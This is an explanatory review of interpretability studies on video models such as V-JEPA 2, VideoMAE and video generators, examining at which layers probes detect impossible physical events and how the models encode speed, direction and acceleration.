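Removing attention across time reduced the detection of impossible events almost to chance but had only a small effect on ImageNet accuracy, so the intervention did not simply ruin the activations. This is better evidence than a layer profile that the transition layers help build the information needed to detect these events. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, because the experiment measured what probes could decode and not how well V-JEPA predicted the hidden parts of a clip.

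"Local" attention covers a wide range here, since seven patches is half the width of the grid. Of the 64 pairings of the eight time steps, 44 are at most three steps apart, so the third row of the table removes more than two thirds of them, including all attention within a single moment. When the researchers removed only pairs up to one step apart, accuracy fell only slightly, to 76.4%, but at two steps it fell to 60.6%. The probe can therefore do without comparisons between neighbouring moments if the model can still compare moments a little further apart. That makes sense for an object that disappears behind a screen for several frames. The researchers did not test removing a similar amount of distant attention, so the loss of accuracy may depend on how much attention is removed as well as on its range.

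Joseph and colleagues infer that the model relies on a shared mechanism to detect direction and impossible events, although it represents them in separate subspaces. The results in the table only partly support this. Removing attention across time eliminated nearly all detection of impossible events but left direction at 0.83, while the combined removal reduced direction to 0.14 but left event detection at about 62%.

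### Scoring clips alone or in matched sets

The shape of the curve also depends on how researchers score the probe. Suppose it gives these scores, where a higher number means "more likely impossible":

| | Possible clip | Impossible clip |
|---|---|---|
| Scene A | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Scene B | 0.6 | 0.8 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe labels both clips of scene A as possible and both clips of scene B as impossible, so it is right half the time. But a test that compares matching clips cancels everything they have in common, and the probe gets 100% on it because the impossible clip has the higher score in each scene.

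Leesangoh, in *PEZ Reproduction*, a personal project to repeat the V-JEPA 2 experiments, reports both scores for the 24-layer model:

| Layer | Each clip alone | Within scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.9% | 73.3% |
| 8 | 73.6% | 100% |
| Best | 76.9% (layer 18) | 100% |
| Last | 72.8% | 100% |

Both columns rise by layer 8, which supports the main finding, but they differ in the rest of the profile. The score for single clips peaks three quarters of the way through and then declines a little, while the score within scenes reaches its maximum at layer 8, so it can't show a later peak. Leesangoh could match the published curve only by scoring within scenes, and also had to guess several details of the method, including how to average over time and how to group clips for the training and test sets. The project is a less reliable source than a research paper, but its results show how much these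 choices can matter.

### A nearly flat profile

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) found a very different curve. Alam trained linear probes on the 360 labelled IntPhys clips, using VideoMAE-base, a 12-layer model trained on Kinetics-400, a collection of short clips of human actions. Accuracy was 69.8% at layer 0 (after a single block of the network), 70.1% at layer 5, 62.1% at layer 7 and 66.0% at the last layer. Accuracy at layer 0 varied by 3.5 points between test sets, so the gap between it and layer 5, the best layer, is too small to be meaningful. Alam considers this pattern consistent with the one-third transition, but a transition requires low accuracy in the layers before it, and accuracy was already near its highest at layer 0.

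The high accuracy at layer 0 may come from how Alam handled probes that did worse than guessing. When a probe scored below 50%, Alam reversed its answers and reported the resulting accuracy, so 30% would become 70%.

With matched clips, a probe can score well below 50% for a reason unrelated to physics. A probe that has learned only to recognise scenes will label a possible test clip impossible if its nearly identical impossible twin was in the training set. It will make the opposite mistake when the impossible twin is in the test set. Reversing these consistently wrong answers makes it look as though the probe had detected impossible events. Keeping all clips of a scene on the same side of the train-test split prevents this. Alam describes balancing the split by label but doesn't mention keeping scenes together. The effect would probably be strongest in early layers, where activations depend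 mostly on the appearance of the scene.

This is a possible explanation, but Alam offers a different one, which is that there were fewer training clips than dimensions in each vector. Under either explanation, the reversal alone raises the score of a probe with no information. On 72 clips, such a probe's score would differ from 50% by nearly five points on average, and the reversal would make all of those differences positive.

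Alam also tried to change the model's judgement by adding the probe's direction to the model's activations. The layer 5 probe then classed nearly every clip as impossible, or as possible when Alam subtracted the direction instead. This was inevitable because the probe measures activations along that direction. Adding the direction after layer 5 had no effect, which Alam takes as evidence that the physical information is in the earlier layers. But Alam scored every change with the layer 5 probe, which changes to later layers can't affect.

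### Harder clips and other readouts

The comparison by Punzo and colleagues, which sampled each model at four depths, used a harder benchmark, IntPhys 2. Its scenes are more realistic, with richer occlusion and moving cameras. Each scene has two possible and two impossible clips, and a model scores only if it ranks both impossible clips above both possible ones. Random ranking succeeds about 17% of the time, because there are six equally likely choices for the top two clips.

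With a small nonlinear probe, V-JEPA 2 scored 16% at a quarter of its depth and 54% at three quarters. This could reflect a sharp rise at one third or a gradual rise anywhere between those two depths. The best depth changed with the probe, even within one model. The attentive probe in this table is a small transformer that reads all the vectors of a layer instead of their average.

| Model | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Attentive probe |
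|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Last layer, 48% | Three quarters, 46% | Half, 65% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Last layer, 39% | Three quarters, 54% | Last layer, 66% |
| VideoMAE | Three quarters, 31% | Three quarters, 35% | Three quarters, 74% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | Last layer, 51% | Half, 48% | Half, 59% |

No model did best at a quarter of its depth, which is evidence against performance being the same at every depth. But three of the four linear probes did best at the last layer, whereas Joseph and colleagues found a decline there. The test set had only 51 scenes, and the score of V-JEPA 2's attentive probe varied by about 12 points between runs, so small differences between depths are unreliable.

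A property that seems absent at one depth on one benchmark can be partly readable at the same depth on another. On a second benchmark of minimally different video pairs, the same kind of nonlinear probe on V-JEPA 2 labelled both videos correctly in 52% of pairs at a quarter of the depth and 86% at the last layer. Guessing independently for each video would succeed in 25% of pairs.

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, probed every layer, as Joseph and colleagues had, and also found the rise at intermediate depth in V-JEPA 2. They mainly studied video generators, which learn to turn noise into a clip. On IntPhys and a similar benchmark, impossible events were easiest to detect from block 22 of 30 in WAN, 21 of 30 in CogVideoX and 17 of 28 in LTX, which is between 61% and 73% of the depth. Esmati and colleagues consider this consistent with the transition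 in V-JEPA, but it supports only the looser claim that impossible events are hard to detect from the first layers.

The researchers also added noise to one block at a time while the model generated a video, then used the probes to score how plausible the result was. In WAN, noise in the first nine blocks reduced plausibility the most, although the probes worked best on much later blocks. CogVideoX was also most sensitive to noise in its first few blocks. Noise in an early block passes through every later one, so it may damage the whole picture and not just its physics. Still, the result suggests that the layer where probes work best may not be the one that most affects the output.

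In another layer-by-layer study, *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues found that probes of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 remained near chance on intuitive physics. The probes detected camera motion well, with the best results at 60–70% of the depth. Joseph and colleagues had examined the same two model families, and Joseph took part in both studies. Harder clips could explain the near-chance results. On IntPhys 2, Esmati and colleagues found that every model they tested labelled only about 55% to 68% of single clips correctly.

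### Impossible events and unusual motion

An object that vanishes also produces an unusual change in the pixels. A probe could detect that change without the model representing the rule that objects continue to exist.

Esmati and colleagues found that a linear probe on the compressed video that enters a generator performed no better than guessing, and concluded that the generator constructs the physical signal itself. But Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, used a fixed calculation to measure how much WAN's input changes between neighbouring frames at each location. A linear probe on these measurements chose correctly in 78% of IntPhys pairs.

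The calculation helps because a linear probe can subtract one frame from the next but can't discard the sign of the difference. Pixels become brighter when a dark ball vanishes in front of a light wall and darker when a light ball vanishes in front of a dark wall. These changes cancel when averaged over many clips, but their size is positive in both cases. V-JEPA 2's early layers may therefore contain the evidence even though accuracy there is near 50%, and the transition may be where the model first puts it into a form that a linear probe can read.

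Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, tested V-JEPA's surprise on clips that they flipped left to right, flipped upside down or played backwards. All three changes preserve the low-level statistics of the motion. A left-right flip also keeps the event possible, while the other two make it impossible in clips that involve gravity or momentum. On one benchmark, surprise rose only for the upside-down and reversed clips, as it should. On IntPhys, it rose for the left-right flips instead. Hu and colleagues measured the model's output and did not probe its layers, but their result casts doubt on using IntPhys to find where a model detects physics.

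Controls by Punzo and colleagues rule out the simplest shortcut, which is to judge a clip from a single frame. When they replaced each IntPhys 2 clip with one frame repeated throughout, the attentive probe's score on V-JEPA 2 fell from 78% to 18%, close to random ranking. Shuffling the frames reduced its score by 24 points. But on V-JEPA 2.1, shuffling didn't change the score of either the linear or the attentive probe. Those probes needed several frames but not their order, which is hard to reconcile with tracking an object along its path.

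### Separating model, clips and readout

Two differences could explain why Joseph and colleagues found a sharp rise and Alam did not. The first is the model. VideoMAE-base is small, and smaller VideoMAE-v2 models also lacked the rise in the original study. It was also trained on far less footage than V-JEPA 2, and it was trained to reconstruct pixels. The second is the readout, meaning the type of probe, the split into training and test clips, the scoring, and the reversal of wrong answers. Both studies used IntPhys, so the choice of clips can't explain their disagreement, but it may explain why the results of Punzo and colleagues and Musa and colleagues differed from both.

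The easiest test would be to repeat Alam's experiment with all clips of a scene on the same side of the split and no reversal. If accuracy fell to about 50% at layer 0 but stayed near 70% in the middle layers, the readout would have caused most of the disagreement. If accuracy stayed flat across layers, the model would be the more likely cause.

A full experiment would train V-JEPA and VideoMAE at several matched sizes on the same footage, then probe every layer of each model and of an untrained copy. It would use the same linear and attentive probes on IntPhys and IntPhys 2, and score clips alone and within scenes. To test whether the rise has to do with physics, researchers could compare each layer with the simple measure of change between frames. They could also train the probe on objects that vanish and test it on objects that change shape. A layer that represented only sudden changes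 in the picture should do poorly when the shape changes out of view, because the object then reappears with no visible jump.

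## How video models encode speed, direction and acceleration

V-JEPA 2 starts to separate possible events from impossible ones about a third of the way through the network, but this does not show which physical variables the model represents. Joseph and colleagues, in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, therefore also probed it for the speed, direction and acceleration of a rolling ball. They used the results to argue for one side of a debate from cognitive science.

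### A physics engine or separate codes

Some cognitive scientists think people use something like a video game's physics engine to predict how objects will move. The engine stores a few variables for each object, such as its position and velocity, and uses them for every task. Others think people rely on different rules and visual shortcuts for different tasks. Several reviews treat the two views as ends of a continuum.

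Joseph and colleagues turned the first view into predictions about a network. The second view predicts roughly the opposite.

| | A few shared variables | Separate distributed codes |
|---|---|---|
| Order of layers | Velocity first, then acceleration | No fixed order |
| Form of velocity | Horizontal and vertical components | Any form, such as separate speed and direction |
| Judging whether an event is possible | Reuses the velocity variables | Has its own subspace |
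| Directions needed per variable | Few | Many |
| Location | At the object | Spread over the picture |

The first two rows are weak tests. A game engine calculates acceleration from forces and then updates velocity, while a video model has to infer both from positions. An engine could also store velocity as a speed and a direction. The rows on reuse and on the number of directions test the disagreement more directly.

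### One ball on a smooth floor

The simulated clips show a ball from above, rolling in a straight line without friction. Each clip has 16 frames and lasts two thirds of a second. In 392 clips the ball moves at a constant velocity. These clips cover eight directions and seven speeds from 1 to 7 metres per second, with seven starting positions for each combination. In another 280 clips the ball starts at rest and accelerates at 2 to 10 metres per second squared.

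There are two ways to write the ball's velocity. The Cartesian form gives its horizontal and vertical components, $v_x$ and $v_y$, and the polar form gives its speed *r* and direction *θ*. For a ball with components (−2.83, 2.83),

$$r = \sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2} = \sqrt{8 + 8} = 4, \qquad \theta = 135^\circ$$

where 0° points right and 90° points up. If the ball rolls the opposite way, both components change sign and the direction becomes 315°, but the speed is still 4.

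### Speed early, direction later

Linear probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but they could read direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the model. Scores for both Cartesian components of velocity also rose at that depth, as expected, since they depend on direction. Direction scores showed the same rise in clips with several moving objects, although the average scores for those clips were low, at about 0.2 or less.

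Speed may be readable in early layers because it requires little computation. Each piece of V-JEPA 2's input covers two successive frames. The ball has a radius of 30 cm and moves between 4 and 29 cm from one frame to the next, so the area that changes grows steadily with its speed. A layer only has to measure the size of that area, regardless of the ball's direction.

Joseph and colleagues found signals for direction in the early layers, but these were tied to particular places in the picture. Between layers 7 and 8 of the 24-layer model, direction suddenly became readable from individual patches. From about that depth, a probe trained on one half of the picture also worked on the other half. The transition therefore seems to be where the code for direction becomes similar across the picture, rather than where the model first detects direction.

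Position may explain some of the early signal, because a ball that rolls right is, on average, further right during the clip. Across the constant-velocity clips, the ball's average horizontal position has a variance of about 2.44 square metres, of which 1.11 comes from rolling and 1.33 from the random starting positions. Average position alone could therefore account for roughly 1.11/2.44, or 45%, of the variation in $v_x$.

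The order also depends on the readout. *V-JEPA-LM* reports linear probes that found direction easier to read than speed:

| Model | Motion direction | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.8 | 81.2 |
| VideoMAE | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| SigLIP, an image encoder | 97.4 | 73.5 |

An image encoder such as SigLIP processes one frame at a time, so it cannot represent motion. The probe on SigLIP in *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) presumably recovered direction from differences in position between frames. Joseph and colleagues averaged each layer's vectors over the whole clip, which makes those differences much harder to recover.

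A model's training target also affects how well it encodes velocity. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that the features of a single frame cannot encode velocity at that instant, because the picture is the same whichever way the object is moving. Models trained to predict only the next frame's features therefore have a blind spot for velocity. The argument doesn't apply directly to V-JEPA 2, whose targets come from a whole clip.

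### Acceleration without velocity?

Acceleration was readable at least as early as velocity. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't derive acceleration from an explicit representation of velocity, but their clips can't separate the two. Every accelerating ball starts at rest, so its average speed over a clip of length *T* is

$$\bar v = \tfrac12 aT = \tfrac12 \cdot a \cdot \tfrac23 = \tfrac{a}{3}$$

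A probe can calculate the acceleration exactly by multiplying the average speed by three. The ball also always moves in the direction it accelerates. A better set of clips would vary the starting speed. For example, a ball that starts at 1 metre per second and accelerates at 3 has the same average speed as one that rolls steadily at 2.

In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) simulated balls thrown at different angles under different strengths of gravity, and probed three video generators, Wan, CogVideoX and Open-Sora. Probes trained on the activations around the ball at a single time step predicted gravity with an R² of 0.41 to 0.81, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 for probes trained on the compressed video that enters the network. The generators had therefore combined information from several moments.

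Speed, direction and gravity were all readable within the first few blocks of these generators and stayed readable through the last block. This doesn't fit a sequence in which velocity emerges before acceleration, or speed before direction. The information was also located in a different place than in V-JEPA 2. A small region around the ball, containing 1–2% of the vectors, gave better predictions than the average of all the vectors, as the physics-engine view would suggest.

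### Angles between subspaces

If the model reuses its motion variables to judge whether an event is possible, it might encode motion and possibility in a shared subspace. Joseph and colleagues tested this with principal angles. In a plane, the lines along (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87) meet at an angle whose cosine is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.87 = 0.5, which is 60°. For larger subspaces, the first principal angle is the smallest angle between any line in one and any line in the other. The second is the smallest angle between lines perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. A floor and a wall share a line and are perpendicular to each other, so their principal angles are 0° and 90°.

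The average angle between the motion subspaces and the subspace for impossible events was 69° to 83° through most of the network, with direction at the lower end of this range and speed at the upper end. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't reuse motion variables to judge events.

However, unrelated subspaces also give these angles. A layer of V-JEPA 2 has 1,024 dimensions, so a random 136-dimensional subspace contains, on average, 136/1,024, or 13.3%, of any other random subspace.

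| Motion subspace | Dimensions | Overlap with impossible-event subspace | Expected by chance | Mean angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, layer 8 | 136 | 12.9% | 13.3% | 69° |
| Speed, layer 8 | 28 | 3.0% | 2.7% | 81° |
| Direction, layer 20 | 400 | 38.6% | 39.1% | 52° |

The motion-direction subspace is closer than the speed subspace to the impossible-event subspace only because it is larger. Angles in VideoMAE-base also need careful interpretation. Alam found that the probe directions for impossible events and for leftward or rightward motion were 90.0° apart, which is about what two random directions would give.

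An overlap at chance level is evidence that the model doesn't reuse the motion variables by taking a weighted sum of them to judge whether an event is possible. But a physics engine wouldn't do that either, because rolling left is no more impossible than rolling right. It would compare the expected velocity with the observed one and store the mismatch as a new variable, which could be perpendicular to both. To test for this, researchers could remove the direction subspace at layer 8 and check whether later layers still distinguish impossible events from possible ones.

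### A ring of direction-tuned units

Joseph and colleagues next examined individual units in the small networks that follow attention in each layer. For each unit, they fitted the activation *y* to the ball's direction:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_c\cos\theta + \beta_s\sin\theta$$

A unit with $\beta_c = \beta_s = 3$ has a preferred direction of 45°, where it responds most strongly. In layer 0 the tuning was disorganised. At layer 8 most units were strongly tuned, and their preferred directions covered the full circle. This arrangement resembles both the primate visual cortex, where different neurons prefer different directions of motion, and the curve units in InceptionV1. The researchers found no similar ring for speed.

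They regard the ring as a distributed code, but a plain Cartesian code would also produce one. If a unit adds up the two components of velocity with weights of 3 each, its activation is

$$3v_x + 3v_y = 4.24\,r\cos(\theta - 45^\circ)$$

This unit also prefers 45°, and the preferred directions of a layer of units with random weights would together cover the full circle. It differs in that its response grows with speed, which the fit leaves out. With the seven speeds in these clips, direction alone would still account for 80% of the variation in such a unit's activation. Fitting direction and speed together would show which code the units use.

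### Removing one probe after another

To count the directions in activation space that carry a variable, Joseph and colleagues trained a probe, removed the component of the activations that it used, and trained a new probe on the remainder, repeating this until the probes nearly failed. Direction of motion required 40 to 50 probes at the transition and up to 80 near the output, while detecting impossible events required about 20. Alam needed two or three probes to detect impossible events in VideoMAE-base, but those probes started from a lower accuracy.

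The number of probes depends on when the researchers stop and how many clips they use. At layer 8, a lower stopping threshold gave 68 probes for direction, but a later experiment with fewer clips reached the same threshold after 25 probes.

The method can also count several directions for a variable that needs only one. Suppose a layer has two units, one that adds the ball's horizontal velocity to the brightness of the scene and another that records only brightness.

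| | Clip A | Clip B | Clip C | Clip D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity (right is +1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Activations | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (−2, −1) |
| Probe: first unit minus second | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| After removing the probe's direction | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1.5, −1.5) |
| After removing the first unit instead | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

The first probe is perfect. After it is removed, the activations are still higher on average for balls rolling right, so a second probe can do better than chance. Removing the first unit instead leaves nothing that correlates with velocity. In general, removing one well-chosen direction in activation space for each number is enough to keep every linear probe from doing better than chance, so removing two would be enough for the sine and cosine of an angle. The 40 to 50 probes therefore show that information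 about the direction of motion is widespread and redundant, but not that the model needs that many dimensions to represent it.

### Changing the decoded direction

Joseph and colleagues then tried to change the direction of motion represented at layer 8 by adjusting the activations so that the probes would report a chosen angle. When they adjusted the activations for only one probe, the decoded angle was still more than 80° off on average, hardly better than with no change. When they did so for all the probes, the error fell below 0.5°.

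As in Alam's experiment, the intervention was bound to succeed if the same probes also measured the result. Joseph and colleagues describe a fairer test in their appendix. They built the intervention from 240 clips, applied it to 103 others, and measured the result with a new probe trained only on those 103. Adjusting 20 probes reduced the average error from 82.9° to 11.9°. With one to five probes, the error stayed above 50°.

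This shows that the intervention affects more than the output of the probes used to create it. But the new probe reads the same layer, so the test doesn't cover later layers. To find out whether V-JEPA 2 uses the direction, researchers would have to pass the changed activations through the remaining layers and check whether the model predicts that the ball will continue along the new path.

That check matters because a model can encode direction without using it. *Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-Video-7B, a language model that accepts video, on simple clips of a shape moving left, right, up or down. A linear probe read the direction from its vision encoder with 99.8% accuracy, and probes inside the language model scored at least 95% on average. But when asked which way the shape had moved, the model answered correctly only 27.6% of the time, compared with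 25% for guessing. Training it on questions about direction raised its accuracy to 99.7% on similar clips.

### Tests on generated motion

Video generators allow a more direct test because their output is a video. Kneifl and colleagues took runs in which a ball would otherwise roll left and pushed the activations towards a probe's "rolling right" direction during the early, noisy part of generation. In all three generators, this made the ball roll right more often than requesting it in the text prompt did. The prompt worked in 30% of runs for Wan and in less than 5% for the other two. Pushing towards "rolling left" never made the ball roll right.

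The intervention changed the output, so it is better evidence that the model uses the information than a second probe would be. However, it added a different vector at each position and time step, and adding the same vector everywhere did not work. The intervention may have worked by specifying where the ball should appear at each moment, without changing a variable for direction.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten*, found a more compact code. They trained a video generator on clips of a weight on a spring, in which red weights always moved slowly and blue ones quickly. When they showed it the start of a clip with a fast red weight, it often continued with slow motion. They measured how its activations differed from those for an otherwise identical blue weight, and added the difference to the activations for the red one. This restored roughly the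 right frequency in 92% of held-out cases, and in 88% when they kept only four components of the difference.

The researchers could also predict those four numbers from the desired motion and the weight's position and velocity in the last observed frame, and succeeded in 86% of cases. This is close to what the physics-engine view predicts. But the edits that made a slow weight move faster also shifted its colour towards blue, so the edits may switch between two learned combinations of colour and motion instead of setting a velocity.

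The same edit also no longer changed the video beyond a narrow range of layers, although Wang and colleagues could still detect the signal for the other motion up to the last block. In a version of Wan with 1.3 billion weights, the edit stopped working after block 12 or block 14, depending on the order of training.

### Beyond a rolling ball

Joseph and colleagues conclude that video encoders use distributed codes specific to each task rather than the compact, reusable variables of a physics engine. Their evidence that information about direction is widespread and redundant is good. Their case against shared variables is weaker, because it relies on angles that unrelated subspaces would also produce and on a count that can exceed the number of dimensions a variable needs. They contrast their result with earlier work on a transformer trained on simulated physical fields, where they say intervening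 along only a few directions was enough to control physical phenomena.

Their study covers only encoders trained to fill in hidden parts of a video, and they note that generators may organise motion differently. The rolling-ball clips contain no collisions, and the researchers didn't probe any of their clips for force or contact.

Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026), in *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, probed 13 kinds of model for contact and the amount of force, using videos of people and robots handling objects with force sensors. Contact was easy to detect. In close-up clips from a camera on the gripper, image encoders did as well as V-JEPA 2.1, so detecting contact doesn't require a representation of motion. The amount of force was much harder to estimate. V-JEPA 2.1 did best, but the probes accounted for at most 17% of the variation in force during contact.

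In the 48-block version of V-JEPA 2.1, the correlation between predicted and measured force within each contact rose from 0.13 at the first block to about 0.5 in the middle of the network (blocks 23 to 35). An image encoder, DINOv3, also improved with depth, from 0.07 to about 0.35, so part of the rise doesn't depend on training with video. The generators did not improve with depth in this way. When Tristram and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2.1 further on measured forces from robots, the correlation at its last block rose from 0.19 to 0.33 on that dataset. This suggests that the forces are partly visible in the videos but were hard to read from the model after its original training.
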